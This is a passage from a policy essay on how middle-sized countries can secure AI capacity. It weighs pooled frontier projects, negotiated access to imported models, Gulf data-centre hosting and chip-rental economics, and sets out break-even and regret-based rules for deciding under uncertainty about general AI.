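A large group can therefore lose some time to negotiation and still benefit from pooling, but two countries that argue for a year would have done better separately. Pooling also narrows the gap with OpenAI without closing it. With ten times its planned €1 billion, Europe's new frontier laboratory would be about eight months behind instead of almost two years. These figures depend on partners spending as efficiently as one country would. If each partner insists on contracts for its own companies, and this wastes half the money, ten partners achieve only what five could.

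The essay cites three precedents: the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. ITER is more of a warning, because its members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped for a first experiment in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure. Airbus had its own capital, binding orders from airlines and responsibility for delivering a product. Gaia-X had a standards association with many members and little money, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

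Members would also have to agree on who controls the finished model. If every member gets a copy of the weights, no government can switch off another's copy, but any member can leak the weights or remove the model's safeguards. If one operator keeps the weights, the others depend on it much as they now depend on American companies. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to what they contribute and requiring a supermajority for large spending decisions, so that no country has a veto. This works better for disputes over money than for disputes over military use, because a government that loses a vote on military use may leave.

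The allied partnership that Belfield proposed in 2024 would avoid the chip shortage by including the United States. Governments and companies would start with a pilot project, increase investment as it produced results, bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. The proposal comes closest to solving the technical problem, but the United States would lead the partnership, so after June 2026 allies would want a written right to keep using the model even if the US government objected.

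American companies have less reason to accept such a plan now than in 2024, because they have since raised enormous sums for their own projects. Allies could still learn something from a pilot and leave if it failed. It would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does.

### Better terms for imported models

For most countries, buying access remains the quickest way to use the best models. Leicht objects to relying on ordinary subscriptions, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers, which would cover the government's own use and set guarantees for contracts between the developer and local businesses.

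Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that bilateral agreements specify access guarantees, rules on data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the agreement. It also recommends that countries keep money in reserve and agree terms with a replacement supplier before they need one. A government needs to sign these agreements, because in June Anthropic could not have kept a promise that the Commerce Department had overruled. Even a signed agreement offers limited security. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which Leicht thought pointed in the right direction, has stalled.

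A second supplier helps most if the same government cannot stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance a year of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 5% chance that Washington stops all the American ones. A country with one American supplier then has almost a 10% chance of losing service. Adding another American supplier cuts this only to about 5%, while adding a French one cuts it to about 0.5%. The real benefit would be smaller, because France's Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for money and customers.

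European allies could keep Leicht's shared fallback, a developer like Mistral, in business by each promising to buy a set amount from it every year. But Chinese open-weight models are already a nearly free fallback, so the allies would be paying mainly for a developer they trust and for new models if China stops publishing its own. A defence ministry would value these benefits more than a tax office would.

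Japan already combines several of these arrangements. It uses American clouds and frontier models, pays for Japanese-language models for government services, and supports Noetra, a company with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the US government could still stop it from expanding. Its first major model is due around 2028 and its robotics model around 2030. Chatham House thinks such hedging suits only countries with the experts to connect many different systems, and warns that buying from rival powers may make them all suspicious of the buyer.

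Chatham House and Brookings disagree about how much countries should do together. Chatham House offers four routes and lets each country choose according to its circumstances: specialise in something others need, align with a superpower, share projects, or hedge. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to build a joint industry in AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where customers care who controls the machines. It estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars and admits that the most likely funding sources would provide only tens of billions. Chatham House's plan is easier to start because a country can negotiate access or change its purchasing rules without waiting for partners.

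### The dispute over national champions

Leicht worries most that national models give ministers false comfort. Whenever a crisis shows that the country needs better AI, officials can reply that the domestic project is working on it, and put off the import agreements that would help sooner. He cites French civil servants who start meetings on an approved video service, struggle with it, then give up and use the telephone. He would let governments support a domestic developer, but only with limited money and without forcing anyone to buy from it.

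Korean companies and academics want nearly the opposite. They are calling on the state to create early customers for domestic AI, according to 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. Brookings makes a similar case for all middle powers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so requiring them to spend even a small share of that on domestic AI would give developers income to borrow against and data from real use.

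States have good reasons to accept some extra cost. People who have trained a large model are better at judging and adapting foreign ones, and the contest has enlarged South Korea's pool of such people. A domestic alternative also helps in negotiations with foreign suppliers. If it won a 5% discount on $1.5 billion of AI imports a year, it would save $75 million a year, nearly the price of 1,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. That could justify a project the size of one Korean team's, but a $3.5 billion project would need a much larger benefit to security or industry.

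Chatham House adds that a country may not keep what it pays for. The think tank regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss, and wants governments to have the power to block such sales. But the sale also gave DeepMind Google's chips and money, which it used to develop AlphaFold. A government that blocks a sale should be ready to replace what the buyer would have provided.

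Requiring public bodies to buy domestic models makes most sense where foreign control is itself the danger, as in a power grid. A slightly weaker model under national control may be the better choice there. Other public offices should compare domestic and imported models on their own work and remain free to choose.

Governments also need a way to stop funding weak projects. South Korea's contest let the state end its support for the weakest team after each round, though Ryu admits that it left the losers with a stigma. If the frontier project becomes a single company, the government will be its shareholder and probably one of its largest customers, and will have no rival team to compare it with.

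## Building data centres to rent out or bargain with

A country can build as much computing capacity as the leading AI companies without training a frontier model itself. It can rent the capacity to those companies and hope that their home governments will treat it better because they need its sites. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this plan. It has oil money, plenty of energy and a government that can approve a data centre without worrying much about public opposition. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that the head of G42, the country's main AI company, sees AI services as a possible export business.

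### The campus in Abu Dhabi

When President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the two countries announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, which the Emirati national security adviser controls, leads the project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, at $30 billion. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are among the partners.

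Most of the campus does not exist yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026 G42's data-centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. If their chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the buildings will provide the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s, a fifth of Colossus 2's total. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) adds that the company will soon deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman.

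Abu Dhabi's government already uses a smaller system. CNAS lists a cloud with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Oracle runs for public bodies and regulated industries. It equals roughly 10,000 H100s, nearly twice what a service for half a million public employees would need even if it used a reasoning model. The Emirates can therefore meet its government's needs with a very small part of the campus's five gigawatts, and most of the campus will need customers abroad.

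The plan has changed since Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces published a map of the Stargate site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. People familiar with the project told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead with more protection, but that officials would probably spread the rest over several sites, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Using several sites would cost more, because each extra site needs its own power connection, cooling and defences.

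Even the Emirates may struggle to supply the power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

### The price of American chips

To get the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Joshi notes that the Emirates have kept several important Chinese partnerships, and that moving away from China has mostly made them more dependent on the United States.

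The terms have since become unusually generous. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. Licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Emirates also joined a favoured group of countries and is the only member outside the multilateral export-control agreements. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, think it is unclear what the United States got in return.

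G42 and Core42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and the two companies must apply to keep it unless they "become U.S. companies" by then, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. So the Emirates may have to give up part of its national AI company to keep it supplied with chips.

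A later American government could also withdraw the exemption. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has attacked it, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of the Trump crypto company World Liberty Financial. The rules change often anyway. The Commerce Department finalised an AI export rule in November (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

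### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia has a similar plan but is at an earlier stage. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, wants to build more than six gigawatts of data centre capacity. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in September HUMAIN was building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast.

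The Saudi newspaper report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026) says HUMAIN is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and considers itself on schedule despite the war. At $38 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 65 megawatts. HUMAIN can borrow more, but lenders will want to see tenants first. Saudi Arabia is also outside the export group that the United Arab Emirates joined, although Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other partners.

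### What a rented chip earns

A landlord's profit depends mainly on the price of computing time and on utilisation, here the share of hours that customers pay for:

profit = years × (hourly price × 8,760 × utilisation − yearly power cost) − purchase cost

A GB200 chip at Colossus 2 costs about $83,000, including its share of the building. It draws about 2.2 kilowatts with cooling, so its electricity costs roughly $1,300 a year at American prices. A GB200 does two and a half times the work of an H100-class chip, so Denain and Wu's rental range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100-class chip corresponds to $3.75 to $7.50 for a GB200. At $5 an hour and 70% utilisation, the GB200 brings in about $30,700 a year and pays for itself in just under three years. Over a useful life of four to five years, its total profit is about $34,000 to $64,000.

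Actual prices in late 2026 vary widely. In October an Indian official cited two winning bids, which come to about $0.60 and $1.75 an hour. The difference is partly due to the chip. Companies that need capacity at short notice have paid extra. Prices also fall as better chips appear, so the price in the last column of the table falls by 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues wrote down the value of chips.

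| Starting price per hour | Utilisation | Five-year profit, steady price | Five-year profit, falling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | $20,000 | −$26,000 |
| $5 | 70% | $64,000 | about zero |
| $5 | 90% | $108,000 | $25,000 |
| $3.75 | 70% | $25,000 | −$23,000 |
| $7.50 | 70% | $140,000 | $44,000 |

Staff, repairs and interest would reduce all these figures. At 8%, interest comes to about $20,000 per chip if the owner repays the loan in five equal parts. An owner who cannot get a long fixed-price contract is therefore making a risky investment, even in a shortage.

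Cheap energy makes little difference to the profit from renting out chips. Free electricity would save $1,300 per chip a year, about 4% of the revenue at a rental price of $5 an hour. Opening a year earlier, while prices are at their highest, would bring in almost $30,000 per chip. The Gulf's energy is therefore valuable mainly if it lets a data centre open sooner.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

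At Colossus 2's efficiency, one gigawatt powers the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s. Rented out at $2 an hour each, 70% of the time, they would bring in about $14 billion a year, as much as selling 550,000 barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel. The Emirates produced more than three million barrels a day before the war. But oil is the better business, because a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, by Epoch AI's estimate for American sites, mostly for chips that soon need replacing.

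Leicht asks whether a country could become an "AI oil state", with enough computing power to influence prices and other governments. He suggests a rough threshold of 5% of world supply, because a major oil power controlled about that share of oil production in the 2010s. The threshold for AI could be higher, because computing exporters have no equivalent of OPEC to coordinate them, or lower, because customers have no stockpiles to draw on.

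In 2025 Leicht thought that the Emirates might, at best, have the equivalent of about 2 million H100s through 2026, perhaps 5–10% of the world total. The new campus and the government cloud will together have about 240,000 when the first two buildings open, roughly an eighth of that. If Leicht's estimate of the world total was right, this will be around 1% of it. Other Emirati data centres add to this, but they would need about 1.5 gigawatts of similar chips to bring the country to 2 million.

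The full campus might not reach 5% either. Five gigawatts of today's chips would match about 5.8 million H100s, which is 5% of a world total of 116 million. Leicht's figures imply a total of 20 million to 40 million at the end of 2026. If that doubles every year, it will pass 116 million between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Better chips would let the campus do more with the same power, but to reach 5% it would still have to grow far faster than it has so far.

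Oil producers also have more freedom to withhold supply, because they can sell the oil later, while an unused hour of computing time cannot be sold later. At the prices above, a GB200 that stands idle for a year loses its owner about $30,000 in rent. Withholding computing power would hurt customers quickly, but a host whose main customers are American companies would risk its own supply of chips.

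Leicht mentions a more drastic option, in which the host changes sides during a conflict between the United States and China and takes the chips with it. He thinks 2 million H100-equivalents might be enough to matter. The chips in the first 200 megawatts would matter much less, and they would still need American repairs and software updates. Washington would also probably respond to such a threat by sending fewer chips.

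A friendlier option is to offer computing power to countries that have fallen behind. Leicht compares this with Qatar, which gained influence in Germany by offering gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. Europe's gigafactories will not open before about 2028, so a host with spare capacity in 2027 could charge a high price and gain some goodwill. But the host would have to leave that capacity unused or be able to free it quickly, while renting out data centres makes money by filling them with long-term tenants.

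Leicht thinks the lasting advantage of such a state would be putting chips into service quickly while richer democracies struggle with permits and power grids. This is more plausible than influence through market share, because power connections and construction skills outlast any generation of chips. But the early record is mixed. The Emirates broke ground in May 2025 and needed about nineteen months to finish buildings for 200 megawatts, whereas SpaceXAI had the first 239 megawatts of Colossus 2 running about eight months after it started work there. The war and the negotiations over chips may explain part of the difference, but a delay matters just as much to a tenant whatever its cause.

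### What the host gets from a foreign laboratory

A host whose tenant is a company such as OpenAI can buy the chips itself and rent out computing time, which brings in more money but exposes it to falling prices. Or it can provide only the building and power, and let the tenant buy the chips. The building and power supply account for about $12 billion of a $38 billion site, and they lose value much more slowly than the chips. Providing only these suits a country whose advantages are land, power and speed.

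The host can also use the lease to reserve some capacity for itself, and rent that share out until it needs it. A tenth of a one-gigawatt site would match about 116,000 H100s, slightly more than Britain's target for all its public research computing in 2030. For a small country, this share may be worth more than the rent, because it provides domestic inference capacity without a separate national project.

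It is hard to tell how much the data centres add to the Emirates' diplomatic influence. Joshi reports that the country has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, some of it on stakes in American companies. When the Commerce Department relaxed its chip controls in July, it cited Emirati help in the war with Iran, trade between the two countries, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A country that built a similar campus but did not offer these other benefits could not expect the same treatment.

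Hosting also gives a country no control over the tenant's models. The June order against Fable and Mythos applied to the Emirates too, even though Stargate UAE was already under construction. The Emirates won an exemption a month later, but it covered chips and did not guarantee access to any model. The Emirates can still run open-weight models, including those from their own institutes, on their reserved chips without anyone's permission.

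Joshi reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate a network of AI facilities abroad for other governments, starting with the supercomputer in India. This spreads the machines beyond the range of Iranian missiles and uses Emirati money and building experience. It also weakens the comparison with an oil state, because the machines are in the customer's country and the customer sets the rules for the data.

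## How to decide when nobody knows how soon general AI will come

A government has to commit money to data centres years before it learns which forecast of general AI was right, and the forecasts range from next year to after 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, advises planners to stop debating exact dates and prepare for several possible futures.

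### Three futures

What matters most for a country without its own frontier model is how much better the newest models are than slightly older ones, and whether foreigners can use them. In a "cheap models" future, older models are good enough for nearly everything, competition and open weights keep them cheap, and it hardly matters who owns the newest. In an "open access" future, the newest models are far more valuable than older ones, but foreigners can still buy them. In a "cut-off" future, the newest models are just as valuable as under open access, but a government or developer withholds them from foreigners.

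A government has three options. It can bet on building a frontier model. It can run adapted open-weight models on chips it controls. Or it can fund computing only for specific uses, such as weather forecasting, and rent general models from abroad.

| Choice | Cheap models | Open access | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier bet | Most of the money is wasted | The national model competes with imports that are probably better | Large gain if the project succeeds |
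| Domestic inference | Small cost, useful for confidential work | Small cost, useful for confidential work | Services continue on an older model |
| Specific uses only | Best value | Good value | Specialised systems continue, but rented general models stop |

Running AI models domestically costs little compared with betting on frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that, excluding chips, an adapted national model would cost single-digit millions of dollars, and the staff to test and run models would cost tens of millions a year. But only chips under national control are sure to help if access to foreign AI is cut off. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control over about 0.1%.

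A country that buys neither a frontier project nor the capacity to run models at home relies on its suppliers' goodwill for access to AI. An alliance with a superpower does not remove the risk of losing that access. Chatham House calls such an alliance a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide it.

### When a frontier bet breaks even

Suppose that a frontier bet pays only in a cut-off. It is then worth more than domestic inference if:

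chance of success > extra cost ÷ (chance of a cut-off × gain from having a frontier model)

The gain here is what the country's own frontier model adds to the older models it could run anyway. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) supports the assumption that building such a model is worthwhile only if the country loses access to foreign ones. If foreign models stay on sale, importing them is cheaper than building one. If they are withdrawn, a national model that trails the frontier doesn't solve the problem.

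One gigawatt site costs about $38 billion more than domestic inference, while Leicht's rough guess for a credible frontier project is $500 billion over four years. With a 20% chance of a cut-off, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Extra cost | Gain in a cut-off | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | $500 billion | 38% |
| $38 billion | $2 trillion | 9.5% |
| $500 billion | $2 trillion | over 100%, so never worthwhile |
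| $500 billion | $10 trillion | 25% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a cheap bet can look better than it is. A smaller budget lowers the threshold, but it also lowers the chance of success. Leicht's $500 billion includes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, as well as $65 billion for staff and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and industries. A government that spends $38 billion would be wrong to assume the success rate of a $500 billion project.

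A state should also estimate a project's chance of success during a cut-off, because a foreign government that withholds its models may well withhold chips too. Leicht considers buying the chips without American interference the hard part of getting the computing power. If a project would succeed 40% of the time with normal supplies but only 15% of the time under an embargo, the state should compare the 15% with the threshold.

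Running costs raise the threshold. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, estimated in 2025 that powering a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about £226.5 million a year in Britain and £67 million in Sweden, according to Computer Weekly. Five years of power for a gigawatt site would add about $15 billion in Britain, raising the threshold from 38% to 53%. In Sweden, the threshold would rise only to about 42%.

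Other benefits lower the threshold. If there is a 50% chance of open access, and a successful project would then be worth $50 billion in better import terms and early use of new models, the threshold falls from 38% to 30%. Reselling the chips matters more. If the state can recover $22 billion this way whenever the bet doesn't pay off, the threshold is about 17%, or 22% if a slump halves the price of used chips.

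The gain from having a frontier model is the hardest input to estimate, because no country has yet gone without frontier AI for years while its competitors used it. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of economic impact among the least robust evidence about AI's future, and trends in compute and investment among the most robust. Builders can price a data centre, and the record of late entrants gives some idea of the chance of success. The chance of a cut-off is harder to estimate because there is only one recent case, and export controls are not the only possible cause. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that heavily indebted developers could fail, although another company would probably take them over.

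On the earlier figures, using year-old models would cost a $3 trillion economy roughly $55 billion a year. If it fell another year behind each year, it would lose about $550 billion over four years, close to the $500 billion in the example. But if new open-weight models kept arriving three or four months behind the frontier, the loss over four years would be only $56 billion to $72 billion. A 20% risk of losing that much would not justify spending $38 billion, even if the spending were certain to succeed. The case for a frontier bet therefore depends heavily on the state losing access to closed models and on open-weight models falling far behind or disappearing.

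A large bloc with an economy of $21 trillion, roughly the size of the European Union's, would lose seven times as much, or nearly $4 trillion in the worse case. A $500 billion project would then need about a 65% chance of success, which is demanding but possible, as it isn't for a single middle-sized country.

### Expected value and regret

The break-even rule uses expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. A government that does not trust the probabilities can instead try to limit how far its choice could fall short of the best one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines regret as the difference between how a policy performs and how the best policy for those circumstances would have performed. It then uses a method called minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

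Suppose domestic inference costs $1 billion more than paying for specific uses alone, but is worth $50 billion in a cut-off because it keeps services running. The frontier bet includes domestic inference, costs another $38 billion, and has a 20% chance of producing a model worth $500 billion more. The table shows each choice's value in billions of dollars compared with specific uses alone, with the regret in brackets. The expected value assumes a 20% chance of a cut-off.

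| Choice | Cheap models or open access | Cut-off | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier bet | −39 (39) | 111 (0) | −9 | 39 |
| Domestic inference | −1 (1) | 49 (62) | **9** | 62 |
| Specific uses only | 0 (0) | 0 (111) | 0 | 111 |

With these figures, if the chance of success is between about 15% and 38%, a government that maximises expected value chooses domestic inference, while one that minimises its largest regret chooses the frontier bet. Below 15%, both methods favour domestic inference. They also both favour it at Leicht's cost of $500 billion, unless the gain is much larger than in this example.

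Minimax regret ignores how likely a cut-off is, so the frontier bet would win in the table even if the chance were one in a thousand. A finance minister should find that hard to accept. The result also depends on how the analyst sets up the table. The cut-off column averages over the project's success and failure. If each had its own column, domestic inference would have a regret of $462 billion in the success column, so minimax regret would favour the bet however small the chance of success.

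A milder version, which the climate researchers also tried, minimises the average regret across all the cases. If the three futures are given equal weight, which makes a cut-off more likely than the 20% above, domestic inference has an average regret of about $21 billion and the frontier bet $26 billion. The frontier bet is therefore the better choice in this example only if the government puts great weight on the single worst outcome.

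Regret is still useful for finding the worst mistake. In the table, the largest regret comes from having no domestic capacity during a cut-off, and spending $1 billion on domestic inference removes almost half of it. Domestic inference is therefore good insurance even for a government that thinks a cut-off is unlikely, because with these numbers it pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 2%.

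Gan applies minimax regret to a regulator who must decide how an AI laboratory divides its compute before knowing how well safety research works. In that model, committing early does little harm unless safety work also makes AI more capable. A government planning data centres can often do better by putting off part of the decision until it knows more.

### Buying the option to expand

Uncertainty tends to make investors cautious. In simulations from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a planner who does not know how much computing power automation will need may invest less than one with perfect knowledge. A government facing this uncertainty can build in stages, first buying the parts that take longest to obtain and keep their value, then ordering the chips later if it still wants them.

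Land, grid connections, trained staff and good data suit this approach because they outlast any one generation of chips. Staff can also adapt imported models in any of the three futures.

The break-even rule shows what this flexibility is worth. Suppose the state spends $3 billion now on preparing a gigawatt site, and spends the other $35 billion only if a cut-off looks imminent. If the warning is always right, the expected cost is:

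$3 billion + 20% × $35 billion = $10 billion

Suppose also that building later halves the gain, from $500 billion to $250 billion. The project now needs a 20% chance of success to break even (10 ÷ (0.2 × 250)), compared with 38% for building at once. But if half the warnings are false alarms, the state builds twice as often, which raises its expected cost to $17 billion and the break-even chance to 34%. How much the state saves by waiting therefore depends on how reliable the warnings are.

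Staging also fails if the state cannot get chips once the danger is obvious. A country that expects its supplier to stop selling models and chips at the same time has to buy some hardware in advance. This is a strong reason to own enough chips for essential services from the start, but a much weaker reason to buy a gigawatt of them, because those chips would lose most of their value if the cut-off never came.

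Each stage should also have conditions for stopping. Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises computing for model developers as they reach delivery milestones, according to RCR Wireless' *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*. A government could do the same at its own sites, releasing money for more chips only when the existing ones are busy and the staff have shown they can run them.

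Leicht objects that a cautious sequence may never lead to a frontier model. A project that starts small and waits for proof could spend years as a weak follower, and European institutions have repeatedly watered down ambitious plans in this way. A bloc that seriously intends to reach the frontier should therefore agree in advance on the full budget and the conditions for releasing the money. Others can treat the early stages as worthwhile in themselves and need not build further.

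### The argument for waiting

In August 2022 Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should start training. An early start gives the chips longer to run, but a late start allows the developer to buy better ones. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total computation by the deadline is proportional to:

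e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. Hardware was improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, which gives a run of about 3.6 years. Better training methods added 0.541 to that rate, which cut the best length to about 1.2 years. A developer who started earlier than that would lose to one who waited.

Epoch AI later updated the estimate, assuming that methods improve faster, about threefold a year, and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year. The best length for a training run fell to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. At those rates, a run that starts two years before its deadline gets less than half the effective computation of one that starts 8.6 months before. For a state planning to release a model at the end of 2030, that means having the final chips ready in spring 2030.

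There are two more reasons to wait even longer. Nobody knows exactly how fast chips and methods will improve, which makes it less attractive to tie up money in a long training run. A developer that rents chips can also wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many more of them for a short time.

But the calculation covers only a single training run and leaves out the experiments, staff and construction that have to come first. It also assumes a known deadline. A government that wants protection against a cut-off does not know when one might come, so it needs to have the chips for essential services running beforehand.

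### Reasons to move sooner

The argument for waiting assumes that the price of a given amount of computing will fall steadily, but in 2026 it rose for many buyers. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware progress, a rise that large cancels six to eight months of improvement.

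Older chips became more expensive too. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) covers a November investor call in which Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said some customers were renewing long leases on Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original price. Nvidia was already shipping its newest systems in large numbers by then, but a state that had bought Hopper chips early would still have done well.

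But a shortage can end quickly. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A government that rushed to buy in October because prices were rising might have regretted it by then. A shortage justifies securing the chips that essential services need, but it is a poor reason to bet on prices.

Gaining experience early is a more durable reason to start. Leicht points out that researchers who move between laboratories take unpublished methods with them, so a new project can learn a lot by hiring them. This may not last, because the leading laboratories increasingly keep their teams' work separate and rely on their own AI agents. A state that waits for cheaper chips could find these researchers harder to recruit.

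The two arguments are compatible if the government spends first on people and small machines and leaves the largest chip order until last. This works only if it can buy quickly when the time comes. RCR Wireless notes that grant programmes follow the fiscal year while new hardware arrives faster, so a project can miss a generation of chips during a slow grant process. A government with slow procurement rules should change them before it decides to wait.

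### Signals for changing course

A government following a staged plan needs to know what evidence would justify moving on, holding back or stopping. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or AI that automates over half of AI research. They also warn against making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were expected to challenge them for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. A trigger therefore works better if it prompts a review than if it commits the government to buying more computing power.

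The reviews need to be frequent. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues published a list of indicators in which AI models were well below experts on the FrontierMath problems. By September, AI had scored 94%. A government that reviewed the evidence once a year could have missed the whole change.

| Signal | Position in late 2026 | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model | About three months in general ability, six to seven in cybersecurity | The lag doubles, or a leading developer stops publishing weights |
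| Access restrictions | The United States blocked two models in June and relented within three weeks | A new block lasts for months, or covers chips as well as models |
| Chip prices | Rents rose in October, then began to fall | Prices move in one direction for two quarters |
| Returns from adoption | Over 80% of firms in a large survey saw no effect on productivity | The government's own trials show clear gains |
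| Use of national chips | Varies by country | Chips stay busy over 70% of the time, or mostly idle, for six months |

Chip prices are easy to misread, and the prices customers pay are a better guide than the prices providers advertise. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while providers were advertising a median of $3.53. A government that switched from the first measure to the second could see a 29% rise when nothing had changed.

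The lag between open-weight and closed models is harder to interpret, because a wider gap makes a national frontier model both more valuable and harder to build. If skilled Chinese teams with years of experience start to fall behind, a new state project will probably fall behind too. When the gap widens, a state usually does better to negotiate firmer access to closed models and store the best open ones, unless it belongs to a bloc that can afford a full-sized project.

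Returns from adoption are the most useful signal, because a government can measure them itself. Over a few months, a tax office or hospital can give the same work to two groups of staff, one using the newest model and the other using a model that is a year old, then compare the time taken and the errors made. If the results are nearly the same, the country has little reason to pay for a frontier model of its own. If the newest model does much better, the government has a first estimate of the gain to use in the break-even rule.
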